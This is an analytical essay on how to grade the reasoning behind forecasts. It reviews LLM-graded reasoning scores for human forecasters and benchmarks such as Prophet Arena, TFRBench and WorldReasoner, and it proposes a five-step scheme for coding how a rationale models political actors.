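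Forecast and Rationale Align had the largest positive weight for both single forecasts and forecasters' averages. Nearly every rationale showed at least some alignment, so most of the information presumably comes from the difference between partial and clear alignment. For single forecasts, Extreme Confidence and Confirmation Bias had the largest negative weights. For forecasters' averages, Timing and Teaming Agree (agreeing with a teammate) had the next-largest positive weights after alignment. The largest negative weights were for Simplification Bias, a mismatch between forecast and rationale, and Inside View (considering only the case at hand and no past ones).

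Most of the patterns correlated with accuracy in the predicted direction. Among single forecasts, 23 patterns had a clearly significant correlation, and 21 of those were in the predicted direction. Among forecasters, 34 of the 36 clearly significant correlations were. When all fifty patterns are counted, including those with weak results, 80% of the correlations were in the predicted direction. One exception was Wallowing in Uncertainty, which means complaining that a situation is too complex to forecast. The researchers expected it to be more common among bad forecasters, but it was slightly more common among good ones.

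The scores identify weak forecasts much better than they rank the rest. When Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by composite score, the lowest group did 0.13 worse than the crowd on average, and the third-lowest only 0.04 worse. Accuracy then rose by only 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three. Forecasters' averages showed a similar pattern, though they improved somewhat more in the upper groups.

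### What a correlation of 0.19 means for a single forecast

Squaring the correlation gives about 0.036, so the composite score accounts for less than 4% of the variation in relative accuracy between forecasts. Knowing the score reduces the typical error in predicting a forecast's accuracy by less than 2%. If the score and relative accuracy both followed a bell curve, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen forecasts would be more accurate about 56% of the time, compared with about 52% using the older measures.

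Some of this weakness comes from luck in the outcomes, so the true link between the reasoning scores and the quality of the probabilities is probably stronger than 0.19, but nobody knows by how much.

A very low score justifies some suspicion. Forecasts whose rationales scored that low have trailed the crowd by a wide margin on average, so a reader with many forecasts to check could reasonably start with them. A high score mostly means that the forecast is not among the worst. Neither score can show whether a particular forecast was right for good reasons.

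This would still be true if the correlation were much higher, because the regression fits its weights to accuracy rather than soundness. A bad reason that tends to accompany accurate forecasts gets a positive weight. This could happen with Teaming Agree. A forecaster who writes "I agree with Anna" and copies her probability will be accurate if Anna is, and the regression will give the phrase a positive weight even though the forecaster has added no reasoning. Finding forecasts that are right for the wrong reasons requires a measure of reasoning that doesn't use accuracy as proof of quality.

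### Compared with a track record

Karvetski and colleagues also compared EQMs with other ways of deciding whom to believe, namely each person's past accuracy and updating habits. They fitted the weights on one ACE season and applied them to the next. The table shows the average correlations over three pairs of seasons.

| Indicator | Accuracy of single forecasts | Accuracy of forecasters |
|---|---|---|
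| EQM score (of the rationale for single forecasts, averaged for forecasters) | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Accuracy in the previous season | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Average size of updates (smaller is better) | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| Older text measures | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Length of rationale | 0.03 | 0.30 |

A single rationale of a few dozen words predicts the accuracy of its forecast slightly better than a whole season of the person's past results. The correlation for single forecasts is low, but everything else predicts them badly too. EQMs are also useful for assessing a newcomer with no track record, though past accuracy is clearly better for judging people over a whole season.

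The 0.55 correlation for forecasters may partly reflect how much people took part, as well as what they wrote. In this comparison, the researchers scaled each person's accuracy by the share of questions they had answered, which pulls occasional participants towards the average. They also included the number of questions each person had answered in the EQM regression.

In a more practical test, the researchers took the first thirty forecasts on each question, kept the best twenty or ten according to one of these indicators, and combined them. Selecting people with good past accuracy or high average EQM scores produced the largest improvements. Selecting individual forecasts by their own EQM scores did little, especially when the researchers took the median. This fits the finding that the scores mainly identify weak forecasts, because removing outliers barely changes a median.

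### New questions and other graders

GPT-4o's training data runs to October 2023, long after the ACE questions closed. One of those questions was whether six-party talks with North Korea would resume before 2014. They did not, and a model trained on text that reports this might give a higher score to the reasoning of someone who answered 2%. The ACE correlations could then partly reflect outcomes leaking into the grader's training data, even though the human forecasters had no access to those outcomes.

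To rule this out, Karvetski and colleagues scored rationales from a later experiment whose questions resolved in the summer of 2025, too late for GPT-4o to have memorised the outcomes. Participants gave a range of values for a quantity, such as a median and quartiles, instead of a probability. The researchers adapted the wording of five patterns but kept the ACE weights. The correlation was 0.16 for 42,809 single forecasts and 0.46 for 2,221 forecasters, only a little lower than in ACE. But the experiment had just 24 questions, so a few unusual outcomes could have affected thousands of the results.

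The choice of grader matters less than one might expect. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rescored all the ACE rationales, the correlation was 0.15 for single forecasts and 0.54 for forecasters. The two models agreed 82% of the time on whether a pattern was present, but most patterns are absent from most rationales, so much of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.56, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The models largely agreed on patterns such as statistical reasoning and the use of polls, but barely agreed on some others.

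Small changes to the prompt made little difference. Shuffling the patterns left 89.5% of GPT-4o's scores unchanged, and dropping the pattern names from its output left 82% unchanged. But scoring each pattern in a separate prompt, on a sample of 500 rationales, left only 60% unchanged. With separate prompts, GPT-4o scored 497 of the 500 as having a clear mismatch between forecast and rationale. It seems to rely on the descriptions of the other patterns to interpret each one, so anyone using only the five or ten most relevant patterns would have to validate them again.

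### Using the scores on AI rationales

All of these results concern rationales written by people. Karvetski and colleagues acknowledge that people can leave reasoning out of a rationale or invent it afterwards, that their findings are correlational, and that they have tested the method only on forecasting. They do not discuss rationales written by AI systems, and nobody appears to have published work applying EQMs to AI forecasts.

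Someone could run the prompt on a bot's rationale and get a number, but there are several reasons to doubt that the number would mean the same thing.

The most serious problem is that the scores work mainly by identifying poor rationales written by people. The lowest-scoring rationales tend to be one-sided, oversimplified, overconfident or inconsistent with the probability the forecaster gave. Language models seldom write like this. If nearly all of a bot's rationales score as highly as the better human ones, they fall in a range where a higher score hardly predicts better accuracy, even among people.

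A pattern also has to vary to distinguish good forecasts from bad ones. Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026), in *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning*, trained an open model from OpenAI to forecast sharp monthly rises in supply-chain disruption. They used an automated evaluator to count reasoning behaviours in its answers before and after training. The behaviours come from a different checklist, but several resemble EQM patterns.

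| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score (always giving the historical rate scores 0.095) | 0.143 | 0.079 |
| Combines evidence into a probability ("probabilistic synthesis") | 94% | 100% |
| Uses statistical modelling | 48% | 100% |
| Uses an explicit forecasting model | 25% | 96% |
| Links evidence to the outcome | 67% | 70% |
| Starts from a base rate | 9% | 50% |

Before training, the model showed probabilistic synthesis in 94% of its answers but forecast worse than someone who gave the same historical rate every time. After training, it used statistical modelling in every answer, so that pattern cannot help separate its good forecasts from its bad ones. Karvetski and colleagues would have discarded such a pattern before fitting the regression, since they excluded any pattern with the same score on 99% of rationales.

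In the same table, however, the model started from a base rate far more often after training, and half its answers still did not. Whether an answer starts from a base rate could therefore be informative about AI forecasts. But training changed many things at once, and Turtel and colleagues do not show that the answers with base rates were more accurate. They also work for the company that developed the training method, and they tested it on a single subject.

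Even patterns that vary may have different causes in bots than in humans. When a human volunteer mentions how much time is left before the deadline, it suggests a careful forecaster, which may be why Timing has such a large positive weight. Metaculus's in-house bots mention the time left, and write out both a Yes and a No scenario, because their prompt tells them to. Timing and Scenario Reasoning should therefore appear in almost every rationale, and they reflect the prompt writer's choices more than the quality of the forecast.

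Prompting a model to use a good reasoning habit also does not reliably make its forecasts more accurate. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 37 additions to a bare forecasting prompt in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, using four models from 2024 and 100 questions. Asking for a base rate first improved the average Brier score by 0.011, which was not significant after correcting for the number of prompts tested. Asking the models to break the problem into smaller estimates made no clear difference, and asking for Bayesian reasoning made the score worse by 0.03. Schoenegger and colleagues did not grade the rationales for the requested patterns, and newer models may respond differently. Still, a prompt that reliably adds a base rate to the text could raise an EQM score much more than it improves the forecast.

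Karvetski and colleagues found something similar in people when they compared 214 ACE forecasters whom the project had randomly assigned to probability training with 199 who got none. The trained group scored higher on five patterns, including Statistical Reasoning and Fact Based, which is good evidence that EQMs detect real changes in how people explain their forecasts. But in this sample the two groups were almost equally accurate.

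The ACE weights also have gaps where AI rationales may differ most from human ones. Breaking a problem into parts and assessing a source's credibility have no weight, because ACE forecasters almost never did either. A bot with a search tool can do both in every rationale. Agreeing with a teammate has one of the largest positive weights for ranking people, but it doesn't apply to a bot that works alone. And if nearly every AI rationale cites sources, the presence of a citation no longer helps to rank them. The grader then has to check whether the model read the source correctly and whether the source was credible.

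For the same reasons, a higher average score for AI rationales than for human ones would not show that AI systems reason better. A bot that always writes in a balanced, specific and well-organised way gets the same boost to its rationale scores whether its forecasts are good or bad.

A language model may still be able to find useful differences between AI rationales. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) used an LLM judge with a different, five-part rubric and found a large gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in how well they synthesised their reasoning, but none in how well they extracted evidence. The EQM descriptions might work too, but researchers would have to refit the weights on AI forecasts and test them on questions and models they had not used for fitting.

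Researchers could start with Metaculus's bots, each of which usually answers a question five times with the same model, prompt and news. They could check whether the runs with higher EQM scores also gave probabilities closer to the outcome. If they compared only one bot's runs on the same question, differences between models or questions could not explain the result, as they could if all the runs were pooled. Researchers would need many questions, because the five probabilities will often be close together.

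## Grading AI rationales against rubrics, sources and later events

EQM scores take their weights from accuracy, so a grader who wants to find forecasts that were right for bad reasons needs to compare the rationale with something else. Researchers working on AI forecasts have compared rationales with a written standard of good reasoning, a reference explanation, and the record of what happened.

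### Prophet Arena's rubric

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* describes Prophet Arena, a benchmark that takes its questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Every model receives the same summaries of ten news sources and the same market prices, so differences between the rationales come from how the models use the information rather than how well they search for it.

To test the reasoning, the researchers asked the models for fuller explanations than usual. An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4, then graded each explanation from 1 to 5 on five dimensions. Its instructions included one example that a human expert had assessed.

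| Dimension | What earns a 5 | What earns a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Ties every fact to a reliable source and gives better sources more weight | Has no meaningful citations, or fabricated ones |
| Evidence | Finds every critical piece of evidence and ranks the pieces by importance | Offers only superficial or irrelevant facts |
| Synthesis | Gives each piece of evidence a numerical weight and justifies it | Lists facts without combining them |
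| Alignment | Derives every probability from the evidence and weights | Gives arbitrary numbers |
| Uncertainty | Explores several specific uncertainties and estimates their effect | Considers one side only |

Alignment is much stricter here than coherence, since a 5 requires a calculation that a reader could repeat.

The next table gives the grades for five models, with GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort. The Brier scores come from 1,367 events, of which 76% were about sports and 7% about politics. The grades come from a sample of 100 events.

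| Model | Sources | Evidence | Synthesis | Alignment | Uncertainty | Average grade | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 3.69 | 3.66 | 4.14 | 3.97 | 3.94 | 3.88 | 0.184 |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 3.69 | 3.64 | 3.26 | 3.58 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 0.188 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.57 | 3.66 | 3.19 | 3.67 | 3.74 | 3.57 | 0.197 |
| Grok 4 | 3.40 | 3.51 | 3.33 | 3.48 | 3.66 | 3.48 | 0.189 |
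| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.53 | 3.47 | 2.93 | 3.39 | 3.75 | 3.41 | 0.194 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.97 | 2.88 | 2.29 | 2.37 | 2.87 | 2.68 | 0.219 |

Synthesis and alignment vary the most, and *LLM-as-a-Prophet* concludes that these two skills drive the differences in forecasting performance. GPT-5's results make this explanation hard to accept.

The model's explanations were much more explicit at high effort than at minimal effort, and scored almost a full point higher on synthesis. Its Brier score improved by only 0.004, less than the margin of error on either figure.

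The market prices may explain why. In a separate test, models that saw only the prices forecast almost as well on average as models that also saw the news, so the articles a model discusses in its rationale may have added little to its forecast. Asking for fuller explanations didn't help either, changing no model's Brier score by more than 0.019 and making some scores worse. The researchers suspect that the longer text is mostly a structured summary, so it may not reflect how the model reached its forecast.

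To check the AI judge, human raters graded 170 of the predictions with the same rubric, without seeing the judge's grades or the names of the models. The human and AI grades differed by an average of 0.37 to 0.44 points, depending on the dimension, and more than 94% of the human grades were within one point of the judge's.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most of the average grades lie between 3 and 4. Suppose half the explanations should get a 3 and half a 4. A judge that gave everything a 4 without reading it would be off by 0.5 points on average and never by more than one. A measure that corrects for chance, such as Cohen's kappa, would be more informative. Claude Sonnet 4 also graded its own explanations and ranked itself eighth of eleven, so any favouritism was too weak to put it near the top.

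None of the five dimensions covers whether the claims are true, which is a more basic problem. The judge should penalise invented references, but the forecaster who thought in September 2025 that Article 12 still barred a dissolution could quote the constitution, a real primary source. That forecaster could then give the legal bar a weight of 90% and derive the 10% forecast step by step. The rationale could earn high grades for sources, synthesis and alignment even though the bar had lapsed in July.

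The rubric also cannot show which weights are right. Before a football match between Real Madrid and Al Hilal in June 2025, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were given the same sources and a market price of about 74% for a Madrid win. Both rationales included Madrid's line-up problems and the injury to Al Hilal's top scorer. GPT-4o went below the market price, to 70%, because of the line-up problems. Gemini gave more weight to Al Hilal's weakness and went up to 79%. Adding numerical weights to either rationale could have earned it a better grade for synthesis without changing the forecast.

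### TFRBench's reference explanations

With a good explanation to compare against, a grader can check what a rationale claims as well as how clearly it argues. Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *TFRBench*, built such references for time-series forecasts, which predict the next values in a sequence of numbers such as daily electricity demand. No dataset comes with a correct explanation of why demand rose, so they had language models produce one in six steps:

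1. A search agent looks for events that could affect the numbers, such as holidays or storms, in both the past period and the period to be forecast.
2. A reasoning agent writes down its assumptions. The search agent checks them against web sources and marks each one verified or unverified.
3. The reasoning agent writes several candidate explanations.
4. A forecasting agent turns each explanation into numbers without seeing the true values. The system measures the error, and a verification agent grades from 1 to 5 how well the numbers fit the explanation. The candidate with the best combined score wins.
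5. If the winner still forecasts worse than a simple baseline, the verification agent diagnoses the failure and the reasoning agent tries again, for up to three rounds.
6. A summary agent shortens the winning explanation, and the system keeps the short version only if it still leads to an accurate forecast.

The error measure is called the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE:

MASE = average error of the forecast ÷ average past error of repeating the value from one season earlier

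If a forecast of electricity demand is off by 30 megawatts on average, and repeating last week's value was off by an average of 40 in past data, the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) is 0.75. A MASE below 1 means the forecast's average error is smaller than the baseline's was in that past data.

Ahamed and colleagues then have an LLM judge compare other models' explanations with the reference on four scales, again from 1 to 5. The scales cover knowledge of the field, whether the explanation gets the trend and seasonal pattern right, whether the events it cites are real and relevant, and whether the numbers follow from the text. On the events scale, a false event scores 1, a real event with no logical connection to the data scores 2, and a detailed and accurate causal explanation scores 5. Most models did poorly on this scale and better at turning their text into numbers. They could describe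 a rise and forecast it, but often could not name what would cause it.

Checking events is a clear improvement on Prophet Arena's rubric, but the references may be right for the wrong reasons. Suppose electricity demand jumps by 10% during a heatwave. One candidate explanation attributes the rise to the heat and leads to a forecast of 6%. Another attributes it to a televised football final and leads to a forecast of 9%. If each forecast fits its explanation equally well, the football explanation becomes the reference because its forecast is closer. The search agent can verify that the final took place, but that doesn't show that it raised demand.

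The references also reflect hindsight. The search covers the forecast period, and after a failed round the verification agent's feedback draws on the true values. A model given only the information available at the time may therefore lose marks for omitting something that was revealed later.

This makes the main evidence for the references hard to interpret. When Ahamed and colleagues included the reference explanations in language models' prompts, the average success rate rose from about 40% to 57%. The explanations evidently contain information that helps with the forecast, but some of it may come from the outcome. *TFRBench* also reports a strong link between better reasoning and better forecasts, though some link is almost inevitable because one of the four scales measures whether the explanation gets the trend right.

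The method would be even harder to use on political questions. Most of the time-series forecasts cover 96 values, and a sequence that long can rule out many explanations. The French question had a single outcome, No, which fits any explanation that leads to a low probability, including the one about Article 12.

### WorldReasoner's record of events

Chi and colleagues compare a forecaster's sources and reasoning with an account of what later happened. Their benchmark, WorldReasoner, contains 345 resolved questions, 248 from news stories and 97 from the prediction market Polymarket. Politics is the largest category, with 88 questions. They tested agents on 120 of the 345 questions.

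Each question has a fixed store of dated articles. The researchers pick a simulated forecast date, normally the midpoint between the question's opening and its resolution, and the agent can retrieve only articles from before that date. For the French question, which ran from 3 September to 8 November 2025, the simulated date would be 6 October. The agent submits a probability and its sources. In some settings it also submits a causal graph, a set of dated events with links showing which events led to others.

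Other agents build a hindsight graph from articles published up to the resolution date. The graph must contain more than ten events, draw on at least twenty articles and include a causal chain at least three links long. For each event that directly affected the outcome, a language model estimates the size of the effect and its own confidence, both from 0 to 1, and multiplies them to get an impact score. The five events with the highest scores become the key events.

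The researchers then calculate two measures:

Source precision = cited articles that the hindsight agents also used ÷ all cited articles

Key-event recall = key events that appear in the forecaster's graph ÷ all key events

Suppose the hindsight graph for the French question produced these key events:

| Key event | Date in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Bayrou loses the confidence vote | 8 September |
| Macron appoints Lecornu | 9 September |
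| Lecornu resigns | 6 October |
| Macron reappoints Lecornu | 10 October |
| Lecornu survives two no-confidence votes | 16 October |

An agent forecasting on 6 October cites ten articles, six of which the hindsight agents also used, so its source precision is 60%. Its graph includes only one of the five key events, Bayrou's defeat, so its recall is 20%. Two events match only if their wording is similar and their dates are within seven days of each other.

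Source precision measures whether the agent found relevant articles, not whether it understood them. An agent that cites a report of Bayrou's defeat and then writes that he survived still gets credit for the citation. One that learned of the defeat from a different newspaper may get no credit, because the measure requires the same article.

### Sources and events in correct forecasts

The table pools the results for six models. It leaves out questions that a model may have encountered in training.

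| Setting | Accuracy | Source precision: correct / incorrect forecasts | Key-event recall: correct / incorrect forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 58.7% | – | – |
| Graph without search | 56.6% | – | 5.1% / 4.7% |
| Search without graph | 68.8% | 63.7% / 61.5% | – |
| Search and graph | 64.4% | 62.6% / 48.0% | 10.8% / 8.0% |
| Search and graph, one day before resolution | 74.7% | 70.1% / 64.8% | 15.0% / 12.9% |

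Search raised accuracy by about 10 points. Adding a graph let the researchers see which events the agents took into account, but accuracy fell by about 4 points. Chi and colleagues suggest that agents can find relevant events and still fail to turn them into a good probability.

With search and graphs, correct forecasts had source precision almost 15 points higher than incorrect ones. They also had higher event recall, but the difference is tiny in practice. Correct forecasts included an average of 0.54 key events out of five and incorrect ones 0.40, a difference of one event in every seven forecasts.

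The gap in source precision almost disappears when agents search without building a graph, but it should appear there too if relevant sources were what made forecasts correct. One possible explanation is that a forecast citing no sources counts as having zero precision. If about a quarter of the incorrect forecasts in the graph setting cited no sources, that alone could produce the gap. The gap also varied by model. Gemini 3 Pro's source precision was 29 points higher when it was right, while DeepSeek V4 Flash's was 4 points higher when it was wrong, though it made only 21 incorrect forecasts.

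In another setting, agents answered questions that had already resolved and could search the live web with no date limit. They got 88.8% right, presumably often by finding the answer. But their event recall was only 10.5%, compared with 14.4% for agents that had to forecast one day before resolution. This suggests that agents could answer correctly without reconstructing much of what had led to the outcome.

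### Removing questions from before the training cutoff

A model given a dated store of articles can still use what it learned in training. Chi and colleagues therefore drop any question that opened before the model's training cutoff, the date when its training data ends.

The filter made a large difference to the accuracy of GPT-5.4, whose cutoff is August 2025. Without tools, the model answered 83 of the 120 questions correctly (69.2%). The filter removed 65 questions, and the model had answered 29 of the remaining 55 correctly (52.7%), so it was right on 54 of the 65 removed questions (83%). GPT-4o, whose cutoff is October 2023, lost only two questions to the filter, and its accuracy stayed at about 53%.

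Memorisation may not explain all of GPT-5.4's drop. Most WorldReasoner questions resolved between December 2025 and February 2026, after the model's cutoff, so its training data could include early developments but not the outcomes. The filter uses the opening date, so it removes many of these questions anyway. The removed questions may also have been easier, which researchers could check using GPT-4o's accuracy on the same 65. With only 55 questions left, the 52.7% has a margin of error of about 13 points.

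The filter still matters when grading rationales, because a model that has memorized a question's outcome can write a careful, forward-looking argument for the right answer, and a grader might find nothing wrong with it.

### The limits of a hindsight graph

Chi and colleagues hired people to check 492 events from the hindsight graphs. The annotators accepted 336 of them, or 68.3%, and skipped 43 that they could not verify. They rejected the other 113 for factual errors. In 60 of these, the cited article did not support the event, in 27 the date was wrong, and in 26 the event appeared to be fabricated.

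These errors could easily affect the grades. If key events are no more reliable than other events and errors occur independently, about 73% of five-event lists would contain at least one factual error. The annotators also did not check every causal link or impact score, and the impact scores determine which events are key.

The researchers compared the graphs with Polymarket prices as an outside check. On 81 questions, the overall direction of the events matched the overall movement of the price 75% of the time. Individual events matched only 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Prices often move before an expected event happens, so some mismatches may not be errors in the graphs.

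Key events can also happen after the forecast. The hindsight agents use evidence up to the resolution date, and Chi and colleagues don't limit key events to those before the forecast. In the French example, three of the five key events fall on or after 6 October. An agent that had read everything in the store could recall at most 40% of them unless it also predicted, to within a week, Lecornu's resignation, reappointment or survival. Low recall may therefore reflect how many key events had yet to happen more than poor reasoning. Scoring earlier and later events separately would help. The agent in the example recalled one of the two events it could have known about and none of the three it would have had to predict.

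A forecaster may get no credit for thinking carefully about the future. Suppose that on 6 October an agent gave a 30% chance of a dissolution because the Socialists might help to bring down the next government. The concern was reasonable, but most Socialists declined to vote against Lecornu, so the hindsight graph would contain no successful no-confidence vote for the agent's prediction to match. Agents that already knew the outcome would have selected the graph's events, and they would have included only what happened, not what else could have happened.

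Rationales that rely on base rates score just as badly. The forecaster who answered 2% based on how often dissolutions had happened in the past would mention none of the five events, even though the reasoning was sound. Often the best explanation for why something didn't happen is that it rarely does, and a graph of recent events leaves this out.

### How news leads forecasters astray

Search improves accuracy on average, but a relevant article can still mislead a model. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four models from 2025 the same 150 questions twice, once without news and once with up to ten news snippets published before each question opened. They read the models' reasoning and identified three recurring errors.

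| Error | Question | Outcome | Probability of Yes without news | Probability of Yes with news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recency bias: giving the latest news too much weight | Will the S&P 500 be above 6,050 on 13 June? | No | 34% | 54% |
| Rumour overweighting: treating speculation as if it were settled | Will tariffs on China exceed 150% by the end of June? | No | 12% | 42% |
| Definition drift: misreading a term because of the articles | Will MATS applications open in March? | Yes | 58% | 35% |

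In the MATS example, the model first took the acronym to mean an academic programme that usually opens applications in March. The news snippets were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, so it answered a question about that event instead.

In Karkar and Chopra's tariff example, headlines about a possible 150% tariff made the model much less confident in its answer of No but did not change it, according to the log in their appendix. In the main text, they report that the answer changed from No to Yes.

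In the S&P 500 example, the model without news had no current figure for the index and estimated that it was probably below 6,000. The news showed that the index was close to 6,000 and needed to rise by about 0.8% in two trading days. The forecast with news did worse, but a failed 54% forecast is not in itself evidence of bias. The clearer mistake was the model's estimate that a rise of this size happens about half the time. If the index typically moves about 1% a day, the chance is nearer 30%. A grader could have found this error before 13 June.

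Karkar and Chopra give examples of these errors but don't count them, so their frequency is unknown. The accuracy figures don't show it either, since each subject had only 25 questions. News made all four models more accurate on finance and three of them less accurate on entertainment. On politics, two models improved and two got worse, each by only one or two questions.

Source precision would probably catch the MATS error, because a hindsight collection about an academic programme is unlikely to include articles about a trucking show. It would probably miss the tariff error, because the headlines were relevant but the model inferred more from them than they supported. A grader has to compare each claim with its source article to catch that kind of error.

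TFRBench's search agent already runs a similar check on the assumptions behind a reference explanation. Researchers could check a forecaster's own claims the same way, using only articles from before the forecast date, as WorldReasoner does. This would test whether the facts in a rationale were true and available at the time, and should catch the lapsed bar in Article 12. It would not test whether those facts support the probability. In the S&P 500 example, the model had the right index level but still got the odds wrong.

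## Whether rationales model the incentives and beliefs of the people involved

A rationale can be factually accurate without mentioning what anyone involved wants. In their earlier study of human forecasters, Karvetski and colleagues contrast two more answers to the 2019 question about a medium-range missile launch by North Korea. One forecaster guessed at Kim Jong Un's state of mind, writing that he will do a great deal to get attention when he feels ignored. Another began to work out how often such launches happen, writing that the last known one was in 2017. Karvetski and colleagues expected forecasters who look for frequencies to be more accurate in the long run, but they accept that a shrewd reading of an unusual leader will sometimes be more accurate than a forecast based on a crude comparison class.

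A rationale can mention a leader without modelling that leader's incentives or beliefs. "Kim is unpredictable", for example, gives no reason to expect a launch rather than restraint. Graders therefore need a more specific criterion than whether a rationale names someone.

### Coding a rationale in five steps

The illustrative scheme below splits actor modelling into five steps, each worth one point. There is no evidence yet that rationales with higher scores come with better forecasts.

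| Step | What the coder looks for | Nearest CHAMPS KNOW item | Nearest EQM pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Actor | A person or organisation whose choice could affect the outcome | K (power-players) | None |
| 2. Goal or constraint | Something the actor wants, or something that limits the actor's options | K for goals, N (norms and protocols) for rules | Dispositional Factors for goals, Situational Factors for constraints |
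| 3. Belief or gap in knowledge | Something the actor believes or doesn't know | O (other perspectives), loosely | State Verbs, loosely |
| 4. Expectation | What one actor expects another to do | K, in part | Second Level Reasoning |
| 5. Effect on the forecast | A change in the probability because of step 2, 3 or 4 | A (adjust, with an explanation) | None |

The match with O is loose because O is an instruction to forecasters to look for their own blind spots, and how another party sees the situation is only one of many possible blind spots.

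In the September 2025 rationale for 10%, the forecaster wrote that Bayrou would probably lose but that Macron could name another prime minister without an election. The rationale gets one point for the actor and one for Macron's options, for a total of two out of five. The forecaster doesn't say what Macron believed or what he expected the opposition to do. The rationale also gets no point for the fifth step, because the forecaster raised the probability in response to "the crisis" rather than anything about Macron.

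Coders should give credit only for what the forecaster wrote, and they shouldn't know the outcome. A low score then means that the reasoning is missing from the text, though the forecaster may have thought it through. People who write only a few dozen words will seldom mention something as obvious as the fact that Macron follows the polls.

### Two rationales that both give 15%

Suppose someone asked two forecasters in September 2025 whether Macron would dissolve the National Assembly before his term ended in May 2027, and both answered 15%.

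The first writes: "Presidents have dissolved the Assembly six times in 67 years. Macron has 20 months left, so the chance is about 15%." The calculation is 6/67 × 20/12 = 0.149.

The second writes: "Macron's party would lose seats in an early election, and he knows it. The Socialists think this will stop him from calling one, so there is a 50% chance they help bring down his government. If they do, I'd put a dissolution at only 25%, because he would rather try another prime minister. If they don't, I'd put it at 5%." This also comes to 15%, since 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.15.

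| Step | Frequency rationale | Incentive rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Macron | Macron and the Socialists |
| Goal or constraint | – | Macron wants to avoid losing seats |
| Belief or gap in knowledge | – | Macron knows that his party would lose them |
| Expectation | – | The Socialists expect him not to call an election |
| Effect on the forecast | – | His reluctance keeps the chance down to 25% even if the government falls |
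| **Score** | **1** | **5** |

The two forecasts will get the same Brier score whatever happens, and the second isn't necessarily better reasoned. Its author had to estimate three probabilities, any of which could be badly wrong. If the Socialists actually expected Macron to call an election, the rationale would still score five, because the scheme records whether a forecaster makes a claim about someone's beliefs, not whether the claim is true. A coder has to check soundness separately, for example by looking for polls or public statements that support each claim.

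Anyone can check the count behind the frequency rationale, and it doesn't depend on guessing what a politician thinks in private. The count may also reflect incentives indirectly, since presidents presumably avoid elections they expect to lose, which would help explain why dissolutions are rare. A forecaster who uses the count benefits from this without having to understand the incentives.

But the count works only if Macron's situation resembles those of earlier presidents. François Mitterrand ordered two of the six dissolutions, in 1981 and 1988, when he had just won a presidential election and faced a hostile Assembly. Macron could not be in that position before May 2027. Leaving those two out gives 4/67 × 20/12, or about 10%. Choosing which past cases to count requires some understanding of why presidents dissolve parliaments. A rationale that gives only the final calculation can be a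 good reason for 15% without showing whether the forecaster has that understanding.

### What EQMs detect

Three of the sixty EQM patterns that Karvetski and colleagues defined come closest to actor modelling.

| Pattern | What the language model looks for | Predicted link with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Second Level Reasoning | Thinking past the next move to second-order effects, such as the response to an action, or the response to that response | Positive |
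| Situational Factors | A focus on circumstances that make the event more or less likely | Positive |
| Dispositional Factors | A focus on dispositions of the key actors, such as their traits or intentions, that make the event more or less likely | Negative |

Karvetski and colleagues expected concrete explanations, close to the situation, to accompany better forecasts than abstract ones. They therefore predicted worse accuracy for Dispositional Factors, which cover what leaders intend; State Verbs, which describe conditions, emotions and perceptions; and Abstract Reasoning, which concerns goals and the "why" of events. They also predicted worse accuracy for third-person pronouns in reasoning about politicians and parties. A forecaster who explains what Macron wants and what he thinks the Socialists will do could easily show all four features.

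The patterns also divide incentives awkwardly. "An election would cost Macron seats" describes his situation, and "Macron wants to keep his seats" describes his intentions. An incentive includes both, so a grader might score the same reasoning as situational or dispositional depending on which one the forecaster wrote down. "Macron is stubborn" would also count as dispositional, although it gets only one point on the five-step scheme.

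The composite score gave no weight to any of the three patterns, either for single forecasts or for forecasters' averages. Each appeared in at least 1% of rationales, so they weren't left out for being almost absent. They add almost nothing once a grader has scored the other patterns. In an ordinary regression with all fifty retained patterns, their coefficients for single forecasts were no larger than 0.005 in either direction, compared with 0.025 for Forecast and Rationale Align.

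They may still be related to accuracy on their own. Second Level Reasoning belongs to the analytical family, in which no pattern had a negative correlation with accuracy. Karvetski and colleagues expected State Verbs to have a negative correlation with the accuracy of single forecasts, but it was slightly positive, at 0.02.

A more basic reason for the weak results may be that GPT-4o scores whether a forecaster discusses an actor's motives, not whether the forecaster is right about them. If half the forecasters who discuss Kim's motives understand them and gain accuracy, while the other half misread them and lose as much, then discussing his motives has no average effect on accuracy, even though understanding them matters a great deal.

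The two 15% rationales would score differently on other patterns. The second cites no past cases, so it would probably score high on Inside View, which has one of the largest negative weights for forecasters' averages. Someone who always wrote that way would get a lower composite score than someone who always counted dissolutions. On average, this is probably the right adjustment for human volunteers, who mention causes far more readily than frequencies. Causal Reasoning appeared in 77% of ACE rationales and Statistical Reasoning in 19%. But this adjustment makes the composite score useless for judging whether a forecaster understands the people involved.

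### Tournament evidence on the KNOW items

The CHAMPS KNOW guidelines used in the training experiments included an explicit instruction to study the power-players, but Chang and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of the ten items.

Mellers and colleagues describe two training modules from the first season. The probability module covered what information to look for and how to avoid biases, and the scenario module taught people to imagine more possible futures, use decision trees and avoid overconfidence. Neither description includes power-players or institutional rules, yet probability training improved accuracy, so people can gain from training without the KNOW items. To find out whether those items add anything, researchers would have to compare people trained on the first six items with people trained on all ten.

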